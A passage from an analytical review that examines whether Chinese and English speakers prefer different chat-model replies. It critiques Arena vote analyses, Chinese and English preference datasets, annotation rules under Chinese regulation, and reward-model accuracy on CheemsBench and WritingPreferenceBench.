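Moondra and colleagues also test random groups of votes, which produce much smaller spreads. That answers the objection only if the random groups are as small as the language groups. A more convincing test would fit one ranking to 80% of the Chinese votes and another to the English votes, then check which better predicts the remaining Chinese votes. With thousands of votes in each language, overfitting would be a minor problem.

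The paper's main result is that five rankings "cover" more than 96% of all votes, compared with 21% for the global ranking at the same threshold. A set of rankings covers a vote if at least one of them gave the winner a high enough probability, even if the others favoured the loser. Rankings with widely spaced scores can reach high coverage very easily. One such ranking and its exact reverse together cover every vote, because one of them must favour the winner. Five such rankings that ordered the models at random would cover about $1-2^{-5}=97\%$ of votes. The reported coverage therefore doesn't show that the real rankings are better than random ones, though they may be.

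The rankings that the algorithms selected support the same conclusion. At the strictest threshold, the simpler algorithm chose seven rankings, including ones from prompts in Malay, prompts in Latin, and Swedish prompts about specialist knowledge. These rankings probably don't reflect widespread preferences. More likely, they were selected because small groups have the most extreme scores, which cover many votes at once. None of the selected sets includes a ranking fitted to Chinese votes.

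Moondra and colleagues also report that most decisive votes cancel out, meaning that another vote on the same two models went the other way (nearly two thirds of votes in the abstract, 72% in the introduction). A cancellation rate of 72% means that the more popular model in a pair wins 64% of the time on average. This doesn't require groups with conflicting tastes, because one person can prefer model A for a recipe and model B for a proof.

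The paper also converts scores to win rates incorrectly. It says that a gap of 50 Elo points, which separated the top 50 models on Arena's website in May 2026, gives the higher model a 53% chance of winning. The correct figure on the standard scale is 57%. The paper's formula uses powers of 10, as Elo does, but its conversion table uses powers of $e$. The top models are still close together, but not quite as close as the paper suggests. The paper also calls them statistically indistinguishable, but that depends on the number of votes as well as the size of the gap. Even a 53% win rate is distinguishable from an even split after a few thousand independent votes.

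Finally, Arena's data doesn't identify voters, so one person could have cast many of the 50 votes in a small language. An apparent preference among that language's speakers might then reflect only one person's taste. This is less likely for Chinese and English, but it matters for the claim about languages in general.

### Other reasons why rankings differ

Even if a careful analysis confirmed that Chinese and English votes produce different rankings, it wouldn't show that Chinese-speaking and English-speaking voters have different tastes.

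Models differ in how well they write and understand Chinese. Jiang, Li and Miao found in *Evaluation Report on the General Language Capabilities of Large Language Models* that Baidu's Ernie Bot 4 led on Chinese tasks and GPT-4 Turbo on English ones. Those models are long out of date, but two people with identical tastes would still rank models differently if one saw only the Chinese replies and the other only the English ones.

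The mix of prompts can also reverse a ranking. In an invented example, everyone prefers model X's answer to model Y's on 60% of programming prompts and 45% of other prompts. X would win with 52.5% of the votes on a site where half the prompts are about programming, but lose with 46.2% on a site like FlagEval-Arena, where 8% are. Zheng and colleagues describe Arena's visitors as drawn heavily from the technical community, so the two sites quite plausibly differ in this way.

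Prompt language is also a poor guide to who is voting. Showdown has better information about its voters than Arena, because Scale verifies its users, allows each only one account and records their location, age and education. About 32% are in Asia and 25% in North America. English accounts for 64.8% of usage, followed by Spanish and Japanese. Chinese isn't among the ten languages that Scale lists, the smallest of which has 1.2%. Even if every user of Japanese, Korean, Indonesian, Turkish, Arabic and the unlisted languages lived in Asia, they would make up only 19% of users, so at least 13% must be people in Asia who write in English or another European language. A ranking of "English votes" would include many of them. Scale can use its records to rank models separately for English prompts from different countries, which comes close to holding the text fixed while changing the rater. The ranking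 in its technical report combines all users.

Developers also optimise their models for the votes. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, quotes Arena's statement of April 2025 that Meta had submitted a version of Llama 4 Maverick customised for human preference. That version came ninth of 52 in the global ranking by Moondra and colleagues. The public version was 86th in Arena's overview that October, although it faced more and newer competitors. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) describes other advantages that some developers had on Arena, including private testing and greater access to data. A developer that tunes a model mostly on English votes might gain more in the English ranking than in the Chinese one, even if both groups of voters liked the same things.

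### A better use of the votes

Researchers could learn more about taste by extending style control than by comparing rankings. They would need votes for which they have the text of both replies, and a way to score each reply for directness. Then they could fit

$$P(a\succ b)=\sigma\big(\theta_{a,\ell}-\theta_{b,\ell}+\gamma_\ell\, d\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the language of the prompt, $\theta_{a,\ell}$ is the strength of model $a$ in that language, and $d$ is how much more direct $a$'s reply is than $b$'s. Because each model has a separate strength in each language, a model with poor Chinese gets a lower $\theta$ in Chinese without affecting $\gamma$. A given model is more direct in some replies than in others, so the regression can estimate $\gamma_\ell$ from votes on the same two models. If it found 0.4 for English and −0.2 for Chinese, then between two equally strong models, a reply one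 point more direct would win 60% of English votes and 45% of Chinese votes.

The estimate could still be misleading. Models may give blunt replies when their confidence is high and vague ones when it is low, so $\gamma_\ell$ would partly measure correctness. Comparing only equally accurate replies would help. The directness scores would also have to mean the same thing in both languages, which is hard to ensure because a yes/no question can soften a criticism in English and sharpen it in Chinese. The result would describe votes on Chinese prompts, regardless of who cast them.

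## Who labelled the Chinese preference data and what they were shown

Datasets for training reward models usually come with more information about the raters than public votes do. This information shows that the labels on Chinese text often don't come from Chinese people, and that people in Beijing have labelled a great deal of English text.

### People reading Chinese

Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) had people who read Chinese compare Chinese replies for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a dataset from the chip company Nvidia. Of its 40,476 samples, 8,063 are in thirteen languages other than English. About 2,400 of those (30.2%) are in Chinese, which is 6% of the whole dataset. The Chinese samples mix Simplified and Traditional characters, so the prompts may come from the mainland, Taiwan, Hong Kong or elsewhere.

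Three to five annotators judged each sample on a six-point scale, from one reply being "much better" to the other being "much better". They had to be fluent in the sample's language but did not have to be native speakers. They had to justify each choice in 10 to 50 English words, so the annotators for Chinese were bilingual, and their preferences may differ from those of people who read only Chinese.

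For each sample, Wang and colleagues then kept the three labels that agreed most, and dropped the sample if even those were more than two points apart. Agreement on the remaining multilingual samples was very high, with a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857, but the filter raises that number by discarding the labels that disagree most. If five annotators could only choose A or B, at least three would always agree, so the three most similar labels would match even if everyone had chosen at random.

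The filter also hides differences in taste. Suppose some annotators strongly like a blunt reply and others strongly dislike it. If three annotators split two to one, the filter drops the sample. If five split three to two, it keeps the sample but drops the two dissenting labels. If 60% of annotators prefer the softened reply in each pair of a given kind, a majority of five will prefer it in 68% of those pairs. A reward model trained on the majority labels would learn a score gap of 0.77 instead of 0.41. It would still rank the softened reply first, but it would overestimate how much people prefer it.

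The Chinese and English labels in the dataset are hard to compare because different companies managed the annotators. Translated managed the multilingual annotators, and Scale AI managed the others. Scale's annotators tended to rate one reply clearly "better", while Translated's tended to rate the two replies as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that the companies may have trained their annotators differently, or that the multilingual prompts, which users wrote before April 2023, were easier. The tendency towards near-ties describes all thirteen languages pooled together, but someone who looked only at the Chinese samples could mistake it for a Chinese habit of moderation.

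People also judged Chinese replies for the Cheems and CARE projects, and for an older dataset called Huozi-RLHF, which has 16,918 pairs. All of these are much smaller than the datasets that language models have labelled.

### Language models reading Chinese

Wu, Ren and colleagues (2026) built *COIG-P*, a dataset of about 1,007,000 Chinese preference pairs, without human labels. They collected 92,784 questions from Chinese question-and-answer sites and forums, civil-service exams and existing datasets, some of which they translated from English. Fifteen language models answered each question. An LLM judge, picked at random from a pool of eight, scored the answers on a ten-point scale, and the researchers paired answers whose scores differed by at least two points. Five of the eight judges came from Chinese companies and three from OpenAI and Anthropic.

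Three postgraduate students checked 240 pairs, judging whether the chosen answer was accurate and fitted human preferences better than the rejected one. They accepted 90.83% overall and 95% in the chat category, which supplies 70% of the dataset. This was a fairly easy test because the students were checking choices a model had already made, and the two-point minimum had removed pairs with close scores. Two equally accurate answers that differ only in tone would often score within two points of each other, so the dataset probably contains few such pairs.

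Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025) measured agreement more thoroughly in *TaP*. They generated prompts for 724 subjects, mostly taken from the Chinese government's catalogue of university degrees, and had 65 models answer them. GPT-4 labelled the final dataset of 261,874 pairs. It scored the two answers in each pair for relevance, correctness, clarity and completeness, once in each order so that neither benefited from coming first.

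Three doctoral students in China, all native Chinese speakers with an interest in computer science, labelled 300 of the pairs independently. Six models, including GPT-4, judged the same pairs.

| Who is compared | Lowest agreement | Average | Highest agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two native speakers | 76.7% | 78.4% | 80.0% |
| A native speaker and a model | 74.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Two models | 89.6% | 92.7% | 96.0% |

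Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences. People agreed with the models more than with each other, which can happen when a judge stays close to the majority view. For example, if each person independently sides with the majority on 88% of pairs, two people agree with each other on 79% of pairs, while a judge that always sides with the majority agrees with each person on 88%.

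On university-level questions, though, the shared view is mostly about which answer is more correct or complete, so raters from an English-speaking country might have agreed with the models just as often. The models' origins also made little difference. DeepSeek V2.5 agreed with Qwen2-72B, also from a Chinese company, on 89.6% of pairs and with Meta's Llama on 96.0%.

Labels from LLM judges therefore reflect the judge's preferences, which depend on how its developers trained it. A judge may have learned something about Chinese preferences, especially if its developer hired Chinese raters, but these agreement figures can't show whether that includes preferences about style.

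### Raters in Beijing reading English

Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) at Peking University hired about 70 full-time workers with a college education and good English to label *BeaverTails*. The paper compares their pay with Beijing's minimum wage, so they probably worked there, and most were presumably Chinese. The workers judged English answers from Alpaca-7B, a small model built on Meta's Llama, to prompts designed to provoke harmful replies. Most of the prompts came from an Anthropic collection.

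The workers ranked the answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, which gave 361,903 preference pairs for each. They agreed on 62.39% of the helpfulness pairs and 60.91% of the harmlessness pairs, both lower than OpenAI's 72% agreement rate, although the tasks differed. Ji and colleagues warn that the workers' similar cultural backgrounds may have narrowed the range of preferences in the data.

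*PKU-SafeRLHF* (Ji, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a second dataset from the university, with 166,800 preference pairs. The team employed 28 full-time workers, and this paper too compares their pay with Beijing's minimum wage. Language models wrote most of the prompts, and three models from the Alpaca line wrote the answers. The workers labelled jointly with an AI system, which Ji and colleagues say made the labels more consistent. The joint labelling also makes it harder to tell how far the labels reflect the workers' own judgement.

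Both datasets contain Chinese raters' judgments of English text, a combination that is usually missing. But a reward model trained on them learns to apply these raters' preferences to English text. If those preferences differ from English-speaking raters' preferences, the model may misrank replies for English-speaking users, and it won't necessarily do any better for Chinese users who write in Chinese.

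| Dataset | Who made the choices | Language of the text | Whose taste a reward model can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3-Preference, Chinese part | Annotators fluent in Chinese | Chinese | Bilingual Chinese readers', in Chinese |
| COIG-P | Eight language models | Chinese | The models' |
| TaP | GPT-4 | Chinese | GPT-4's |
| BeaverTails | About 70 workers in Beijing | English | Probably Chinese raters', but in English |
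| PKU-SafeRLHF | 28 workers in Beijing, with an AI system | English | A mixture of the workers' and the AI system's |

Translated labels, described earlier, would add a sixth row.

BeaverTails allows a rough comparison with Western labels. The team tuned one copy of Alpaca-7B on a single overall ranking by the Beijing workers and another on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset whose raters were largely in the United States. GPT-4 then compared each tuned model with the original. For helpfulness, it preferred the model tuned on the Beijing labels 65.07% of the time and the model tuned on HH-RLHF 64.93% of the time. For harmlessness, the figures were 68.64% and 66.21%. GPT-4 thus rated the two tuned models about equally, but this doesn't isolate the effect of the raters, because the prompts and answers also differed and GPT-4 has its own biases.

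Having native English speakers label a few hundred BeaverTails pairs under the same instructions would be a cheaper and better comparison. It would provide two of the four cells, using the same text for both.

### What the instructions ask for

Holding the instructions fixed matters because annotators' choices depend partly on them. Under the BeaverTails instructions, if two answers are similarly safe, the one with more evidence, a more neutral stance, less legal risk and "less ambiguous wording" counts as safer. When judging helpfulness, workers should set law and morality aside and favour the more specific and persuasive answer. A flat refusal counts as safe, but an answer that adds advice and explains the legal or moral problem should rank above it.

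Some of these rules directly affect style, such as the rule against ambiguous wording, which favours explicit answers whatever the worker's upbringing. Suppose 60% of workers prefer the vaguer of two replies, but 80% follow the rule and choose the clearer one. If the other 20% follow their own taste, and 40% of them prefer the clearer reply, it gets $0.8+0.2\times0.4=88\%$ of the labels. A reward model would then score the clearer reply much higher, although most of the workers like it less.

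The four criteria in TaP have a similar effect. In the café example, Response A states when the money runs out, while Response B only hints at a problem, so A should score higher for clarity and probably for completeness. B gets no credit under any of the criteria for thanking the user or respecting their experience. A native speaker who applied the criteria carefully might choose A even though they would prefer to receive B.

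In *Safe RLHF* (2023), a companion project to BeaverTails, workers agreed with each other 61.65% of the time when they gave one overall preference. When they judged helpfulness and safety separately, they agreed 69.00% of the time on helpfulness and 66.53% on safety. Quality checks also accepted at least 90% of the separate judgements but fewer than 80% of the overall ones. The rise of five to seven points in agreement from changing the task is about as large as the six-point effect of culture in the earlier worked example. Researchers who gave the two groups different instructions could easily mistake the effect of the instructions for an effect of culture.

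### Chinese rules for annotators

Chinese law also requires written instructions for many commercial models. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect on 15 August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 8 requires developers to write clear and specific annotation rules, train annotators, assess label quality and check a sample for accuracy. The annotation rules must comply with the rest of the Measures, which require services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that endangers national security or incites subversion of the state.

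A national standard, GB/T 45674-2025, took effect in November 2025 and sets more detailed security requirements for annotation platforms, rules, staff and checks. It distinguishes annotation that makes a model more capable from annotation that makes its output safe.

A label made under these rules partly reflects whether a reply complies with them. An annotator who likes a reply that gives a frank opinion about a political leader may still have to mark it as unsafe. Labels made for American companies aren't purely personal either, since those annotators also follow written rules, but in China regulation sets some of the rules' content.

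This should matter most for political and other sensitive topics, because the Measures contain no instruction to prefer a gentle warning about a café's cash flow to a blunt one. However, a reward model that has learned to favour evasive replies on politics might also favour them on other topics, although nobody seems to have tested this.

The research datasets don't show what annotators at Chinese companies do under these rules. BeaverTails appeared a month before the Measures took effect, and its instructions already treated strong opinions about current politics as unsafe, including comments on the American president and the Chinese government. PKU-SafeRLHF's list of harms begins with endangering national security and includes disrupting public order, neither of which is on the BeaverTails list. The wording resembles Chinese law, but the team based its severity scale mainly on American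 and European sources, such as film ratings.

### Different replies to choose from

Raters can choose only between the replies they are shown, and chat models write different replies in Chinese and English. Jackson Lu, Lesley Luyang Song and Lu Doris Zhang studied this difference in "Cultural Tendencies in Generative AI" (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). According to MIT Sloan's press release, *Generative AI's hidden cultural tendencies* (2025), they gave OpenAI's GPT and Baidu's ERNIE a large set of questionnaires and puzzles from cultural psychology. For each measure, they collected 100 responses in English and 100 in Chinese.

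One group of measures covered independent and interdependent views of the self. According to MIT Sloan's *Generative AI isn’t culturally neutral, research finds*, the models rated statements such as "I respect decisions made by my group" and chose between pictures of overlapping circles that stood for a person and their family, friends or colleagues. The other group covered analytic thinking, in which people rely on logic and consider things separately, and holistic thinking, in which they pay more attention to context. For example, the models judged whether someone's behaviour came from their personality or their situation.

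Both models gave more interdependent and holistic answers in Chinese than in English. Telling them in English to answer as a Chinese person shifted their answers in the same direction. The two MIT accounts give the direction of these shifts but not their size, which can't be inferred from the number of responses either. Unlike answers from 100 people, 100 answers from one model mainly show how consistently it responds, so even a small shift can be statistically significant.

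In the most relevant test, GPT gave advice on an insurance slogan. One option promised security for "your future" and the other for "your family's future". GPT leaned towards the family version in Chinese and the individual version in English. The slogans differ in little besides collectivist framing, so they are close to an ideal preference pair for testing it.

The result also complicates the case against LLM judges. If GPT favours family reasons when it reads Chinese, a reward model trained on its labels may pick up some collectivist framing. But GPT's task was to advise a company, so it may have been predicting what customers would like. The study didn't measure what Chinese readers choose, so it doesn't show whether that prediction is right.

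*Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, the August 2026 study of model advice mentioned earlier, shows a similar shift. For each question about work, friends, relationships or family, eight models also had to choose one of three actions: confronting the other person or an authority directly, taking a less direct route such as mediation, or stepping back. The study's East Asia figures combine Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

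| How the model received and answered the question | Chose confrontation |
|---|---|
| In English throughout | 34.1% |
| Question translated into an East Asian language and back, answer in English | 33.0% |
| English question, with an instruction to answer in English as a native speaker of the East Asian language | 28.0% |
| Question in the East Asian language, answer in English | 25.0% |
| In the East Asian language throughout | 23.0% |

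Translation errors explain little of the drop, since translating a question and then back again barely changed the result. Most of the change came from the language of the question, even when the model answered in English. The instruction to act as a native speaker produced only about half the change, so it is a poor substitute for using the language.

Confrontation here refers to what the model advises the user to do, not how direct the reply is. A model can bluntly tell the user to let a matter drop. When a language model rated the replies for directness, it generally rated answers from a "native speaker" persona as more direct than answers written in the language itself, although the gap varied between languages. Replies written in East Asian languages also contained fewer tentative words than the English ones, by about a third of a standard deviation. So the advice became less confrontational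 without becoming more hedged. But the researchers counted words after translating the replies into English, which may have removed some of the softening.

The results also depend on the model. Averaged over the twelve languages other than English, Claude Opus 4.6 chose confrontation 19.3% of the time when working in the language, and Gemma-4-31B 46.3%. That difference is more than twice the gap between English and the East Asian languages. Political answers depend on the language as well. *Model Audit*, a web page accompanying a 2026 study of state media's influence on language models, reports that nine commercial models answering 828 political questions gave more favourable accounts of Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English.

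The models used to generate a dataset's responses partly determine which preferences raters can express. In HelpSteer3-Preference, all 17 models came from American or French companies, and annotators had instructions to penalise replies in the wrong language. Some of the Chinese labels may therefore reward a response simply for being in Chinese. COIG-P used many Chinese models, so its responses probably sound more natural, but people didn't choose between them.

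Raters with the same tastes can appear to have opposite ones if they are shown different replies. Suppose raters in both languages prefer a directness of 3 on a scale from 1 (a vague hint) to 5 (very blunt). If models write Chinese replies between 1 and 3 and English replies between 3 and 5, Chinese-speaking raters will always choose the more direct reply and English-speaking raters the less direct one. An analyst who saw only the labels would conclude that Chinese-speaking raters like directness and English-speaking raters dislike it. To avoid this, researchers would have to write replies that cover the whole scale in both languages instead of using the models' own replies.

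## Reward models tested on Chinese and English human judgements

A reward model that misranks replies for Chinese raters should have low accuracy on pairs that Chinese raters have labelled. CheemsBench, which is entirely in Chinese, and WritingPreferenceBench, which has separate sets of Chinese and English pairs, help to test this. Other multilingual benchmarks are less useful here because M-RewardBench, which *CroCo* (2026) uses to check its reward models, consists of English pairs translated into other languages, and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests reward models on culture-specific items.

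### Ranking five responses in Chinese

Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company, built CheemsBench from 1,146 prompts in existing Chinese datasets and 1,346 from real users (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025, *CHEEMS*). For each prompt, they collected five responses from a pool of models that included Qwen2, Llama 3.1, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

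Annotators compared three of the five responses at a time. One annotator ranked responses 1, 2 and 3, another ranked 2, 3 and 4, and so on, wrapping around to 5, 1 and 2. Together, the five tasks cover every pair, comparing neighbours (including 5 and 1) twice and the other five pairs once.

In each task, annotators first scored the responses from 0 to 5 for harmlessness, truthfulness and helpfulness. If two responses had the same score, they chose between them by overall preference, without detailed criteria. Tone probably matters most in these tie-breaks.

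The five rankings can contradict each other, so Wen and colleagues draw an arrow from the better response to the worse one for every judgment and look for loops. They merge the responses in a loop into a tie and repeat until no loops remain. In their example, one annotator ranked response 5 above response 4, but the final ranking puts 1 first, then 2 and 3 tied, then 4 and 5 tied, presumably because another annotator preferred 4 to 5. The conflict rate between the original judgments and the final rankings was 20% for the existing prompts and 22% for the users' prompts. When GPT-4o did the labelling, the rates were 26% and 32%.

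Ties don't count towards a reward model's accuracy. Each prompt has five responses, which make ten pairs, or 24,920 pairs across all prompts. The benchmark has only 17,600 comparisons, so about 29% of the pairs dropped out. Pairs that divide annotators are the most likely to drop out. If 60% of annotators prefer the softer of two otherwise equal replies, two independent annotators would disagree 48% of the time, and the pair would become a tie.

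As a quality check, two annotators label each prompt independently and must reach 90% agreement. They discuss disagreements and settle them by the guidelines instead of by personal judgment, and they escalate unresolved cases, if necessary to the algorithm developers. The final labels therefore reflect what 29 trained graduates agreed on under shared rules, which include adhering to "core socialist values" and avoiding redundant information.

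### Scores on CheemsBench

The leading open reward models scored far lower on CheemsBench than on RewardBench, the standard English benchmark.

| Reward model | RewardBench | CheemsBench, existing prompts | CheemsBench, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 93.8% | 75.4% | 74.8% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 94.1% | 75.0% | 72.2% |
| Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B | 93.3% | 75.5% | 73.1% |
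| CheemsRM, the team's own model | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

RewardBench mostly tests whether a model can identify unsafe answers, factual errors and ignored instructions, while CheemsBench tests whether its rankings match people's judgements of which response is better overall. The drop of about 20 points between them therefore does not by itself show the effect of applying English speakers' preferences to Chinese. *RewardBench 2* (2025) separates these two kinds of test when it compares benchmarks. Reward models also did best on CheemsBench's reasoning prompts, where answers are more clearly right or wrong.

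The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) allows a fairer comparison because it includes two tests of human preferences. Four reward models scored between 59% and 67% on the human-preference part of PPE, a general benchmark, and between 50% and 61% on the Qwen team's internal set of Chinese human preferences. That suggests a gap of five to nine points. The two tests still use different response pairs and raters, so even this smaller gap may not necessarily come from differences in raters' taste.

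### What Chinese labels added

Wen and colleagues also built a training set, CheemsPreference. Annotators labelled responses to 3,260 prompts by the same method as the benchmark, which gave 37,618 comparisons. GPT-4o labelled responses to another 27,861 prompts, with 332,370 comparisons. The team trained a reward model on the human labels and used it to filter out GPT-4o's inconsistent ones. They also balanced the number of pairs won by the longer response with the number won by the shorter one.

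| Labels used for training | RewardBench | CheemsBench, existing prompts | CheemsBench, users' prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 82.2% | 77.8% | 74.3% |
| GPT-4o, after filtering and balancing | 91.7% | 83.7% | 82.6% |
| Annotators only | 89.7% | 85.2% | 82.3% |
| Annotators and filtered GPT-4o (CheemsRM) | 91.9% | 85.7% | 83.2% |

A Chinese reward model trained on the annotators' labels did better than one trained on about nine times as many unfiltered labels from GPT-4o. This is good evidence that GPT-4o is an imperfect substitute for these annotators, but weaker evidence of preferences specific to Chinese readers. The training labels followed the same protocol as the benchmark labels and may have come from the same people, so a model trained on them could gain accuracy by learning the project's rules, such as the one against redundancy, as well as Chinese readers' preferences.

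An English control would help explain the Chinese gain. A second team could follow the same protocol with English-speaking annotators and train a reward model on their labels. If that model gained ten points on the team's own benchmark, most of the Chinese gain would probably come from matching the protocol.

Wen and colleagues compared existing datasets by training the same model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on each. Trained on Huozi, the best older Chinese dataset, the model predicted Chinese annotators' choices with 72.8% accuracy on the existing prompts and 68.2% on the users' prompts. Trained on UltraFeedback, an English dataset, it reached 76.8% and 74.8%. The raters' culture therefore can't be the main influence on these scores, although the Chinese datasets were also small or narrow.

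CheemsRM scored 91.9% on RewardBench, only slightly below the 94.3% of the best model tested. Training on Chinese annotators' judgements therefore did little harm to its accuracy on English questions of correctness and safety. RewardBench gives almost no evidence about whether English speakers would like the tone of the responses it scores highly.

A further test suggests that the Chinese annotators mostly rewarded qualities that are not specifically Chinese. In the test, 26 reward models each picked the best of 32 responses to a prompt. CheemsBench scores predicted the quality of the models' picks better than RewardBench scores did, in both English and Chinese. However, GPT-4o judged the English picks, so the test doesn't show that English-speaking people would have agreed.

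### Long responses

Cheems annotators tended to choose the longer response when the difference in length was moderate, but the shorter one when the difference was very large. GPT-4o also favoured longer responses at moderate differences but, unlike the annotators, it favoured whichever response came later.

In the benchmark, the responses annotators chose were slightly shorter on average than the ones they rejected (437 characters versus 454 for the existing prompts, and 437 versus 446 for the users' prompts). In GPT-4o's part of the training data, the chosen responses were 16% longer than the rejected ones.

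Users of Scale AI's Showdown, by contrast, favoured even much longer replies. This difference is weak evidence that Chinese readers are less patient with long answers, because the Cheems guidelines discourage redundancy, while Showdown users write in many languages and could vote as they liked. Wen and colleagues themselves describe the annotators' length preferences as not very pronounced.

### Writing in two languages

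WritingPreferenceBench comes closer to comparing the two groups, because one team collected judgments in both languages with the same scoring scale. Ying, Li and colleagues, who worked with ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, and M-A-P, a non-profit research community, present it in *Beyond Correctness* (2026). The benchmark has 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs in genres from poetry and fiction to advertisements and cover letters.

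Two writing instructors planned the prompts, and 20 language models answered them. An automatic filter removed about 15% of the responses for serious errors in grammar or fact, or for ignoring the prompt. Four annotators with native or near-native English scored the English texts, and seven native speakers of Mandarin scored the Chinese ones. They gave 3 for creative writing, 2 for competent but predictable writing, 1 for formulaic writing and 0 for unusable writing.

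The team kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators preferred the same text, the scores differed by at least one point, and the lengths didn't differ too much. If the score gap is an average over the annotators, the one-point minimum removes many contested pairs. For instance, if two annotators put text A one point ahead and the third puts text B one point ahead, the average gap is a third of a point.

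The team tested four standard reward models, which give each text a score, and three generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before they choose.

| Reward model | Kind | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| AceMath-7B | Standard | 46.8% | 53.5% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | Standard | 62.6% | 55.6% |
| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 53.1% | 52.0% |
| Skywork-Gemma-2-27B | Standard | 46.8% | 51.2% |
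| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B | Generative | 56.8% | 50.3% |
| RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-14B | Generative | 62.5% | 62.6% |
| RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B | Generative | 81.8% | 73.3% |

With samples of this size, a difference of less than about five points between a model's English and Chinese scores could be due to chance. Three models scored clearly higher in English, and one scored clearly higher in Chinese. Averaged over all seven models, the English score was only 1.7 points higher.

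The abstract gives 81.8% as the accuracy of generative reward models, but that is one model's score in English. The three generative models average 67.0% in English and 62.1% in Chinese. The text also gives 64.5% as the best Chinese score of a generative model, while the table gives 73.3%. The 64.5% is almost exactly the average of the three models' six scores across both languages, so it may be a mislabelled average.

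AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B have identical English scores in all eight genres. This is almost certainly a copying error, which would make at least one row wrong. AceMath-7B is also the only model that clearly does better in Chinese, so the error makes that finding less reliable.

The highest score, for RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, is also doubtful. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports only 59.8% for this model on the same benchmark. The paper doesn't name the language, but its scores for several other models match the English scores exactly. If it also tested this model on the English pairs, the result is 22 points lower than Ying and colleagues reported, and the model's apparent advantage in English over Chinese would reverse. The order of the texts may explain part of the difference, because changing the order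 moved this model's accuracy by up to 12 points on another benchmark.

### Why accuracy might be lower in Chinese

Even a reliable gap between the languages would have several possible causes. Let $c$ be the share of pairs on which the reward model agrees with the group's majority taste, and $q$ the share of labels that match that taste. If the two kinds of error are independent, the measured accuracy $a$ satisfies

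$$a-\tfrac12 = 2\left(c-\tfrac12\right)\left(q-\tfrac12\right).$$

A model with a weaker command of Chinese would miss puns or allusions, which lowers $c$. If the Chinese texts in a pair are closer in quality, the model and the annotators make more mistakes, so $c$ and $q$ both fall. Careless or confused annotators lower $q$. If Chinese readers want something different from what the model has learned to reward, $c$ falls even if the model's command of Chinese is perfect.

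The measured accuracy can't distinguish these causes. Suppose that in English the model agrees with the majority 85% of the time ($c=0.85$) and the labels do 95% of the time ($q=0.95$), which gives an accuracy of 81.5%. Accuracy in Chinese would fall to about 73% if either the labels became less reliable ($q=0.83$) or the model agreed less often with the majority ($c=0.76$). The model is worse in Chinese only in the second case, and even then its accuracy doesn't show whether it misunderstands the texts or favours different responses from the majority.

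In *Beyond Correctness*, annotators scored the preferred text higher by an average of 1.45 points in the Chinese pairs and 1.31 in the English pairs, which suggests the Chinese pairs should be slightly easier to rank. But the seven Chinese annotators may have used the four-point scale differently from the four English ones.

Length could also create a gap. Despite the attempt to match lengths, the preferred English texts were on average 73% longer than the rejected ones, while the preferred Chinese texts were only 28% longer. A few very long texts raise both averages, but the medians also differ, at 21% and 10%. A reward model that favoured longer texts would therefore tend to do better in English.

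For *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), one native English speaker and one native Chinese speaker checked an LLM judge's choices on roughly 100 pairs. The judge agreed with them about equally (Cohen's kappa of 0.657 for English and 0.646 for Chinese). This is evidence against the judge having a large general problem with Chinese, but one person can't represent a language. Equal scores also wouldn't prove that the two groups have the same taste, because a judge could agree with both people on which answer is more helpful but with only one of them on tone.

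### A reversal by genre

Accuracy below 50% is more informative than a modest drop. A model that can't process Chinese should be right about 50% of the time by chance, and noisy labels also pull accuracy towards 50%. In the formula, as long as most labels are right, accuracy can fall below 50% only if $c$ does, which means that the model tends to give higher scores to the responses annotators like less.

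Ying and colleagues also tested 14 LLM judges, and averaging their published scores by genre shows such a case.

| Genre | LLM judges, English | LLM judges, Chinese | Reward models, English | Reward models, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional documents | 61.7% | 46.5% | 61.6% | 57.7% |
| Promotional writing | 59.6% | 37.5% | 58.9% | 49.0% |
| Fiction | 53.2% | 65.7% | 55.0% | 61.6% |

All 14 judges scored below 50% on Chinese promotional writing, which includes advertisements, speeches and product reviews, while 12 of them scored above 50% on the English pairs. Weak Chinese does not explain this well, because the same judges did better on Chinese fiction than on English fiction. The reward models show a weaker version of the same pattern, although their English averages include the suspect rows.

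In promotional writing, the judges' preferences seem to match each other but not the Chinese annotators'. This is the strongest hint of a difference in preferences in either benchmark, but it may have nothing to do with nationality. The scoring guide tells annotators to mark down rigid templates, such as a subheading on every paragraph. If models used such templates more in Chinese advertisements and the judges scored them highly, the judges and annotators would disagree even if English-speaking readers disliked the templates just as much.

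The evidence is also limited. The percentages imply about 118 Chinese promotional pairs, and all the judges saw the same ones, so their agreement doesn't count as 14 independent confirmations. Results for the smallest genres are mostly noise. Ying and colleagues describe AceMath's 18.2% on Chinese poetry as part of a catastrophic failure, but two correct choices out of 11 would give that percentage.

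Functional documents include cover letters and letters of thanks or apology, where deference and politeness plausibly matter, but *Beyond Correctness* has no separate results for those letters. Its annotators looked for creativity, style and emotional effect, so a letter they found too blunt could still have scored well.

### Re-rating the same pairs

Chinese-speaking and English-speaking raters did not judge the same pairs in either benchmark. In WritingPreferenceBench, even the prompts differ between the languages, because the instructors adapted the Chinese ones to Mandarin conventions and kept the English ones culturally neutral.

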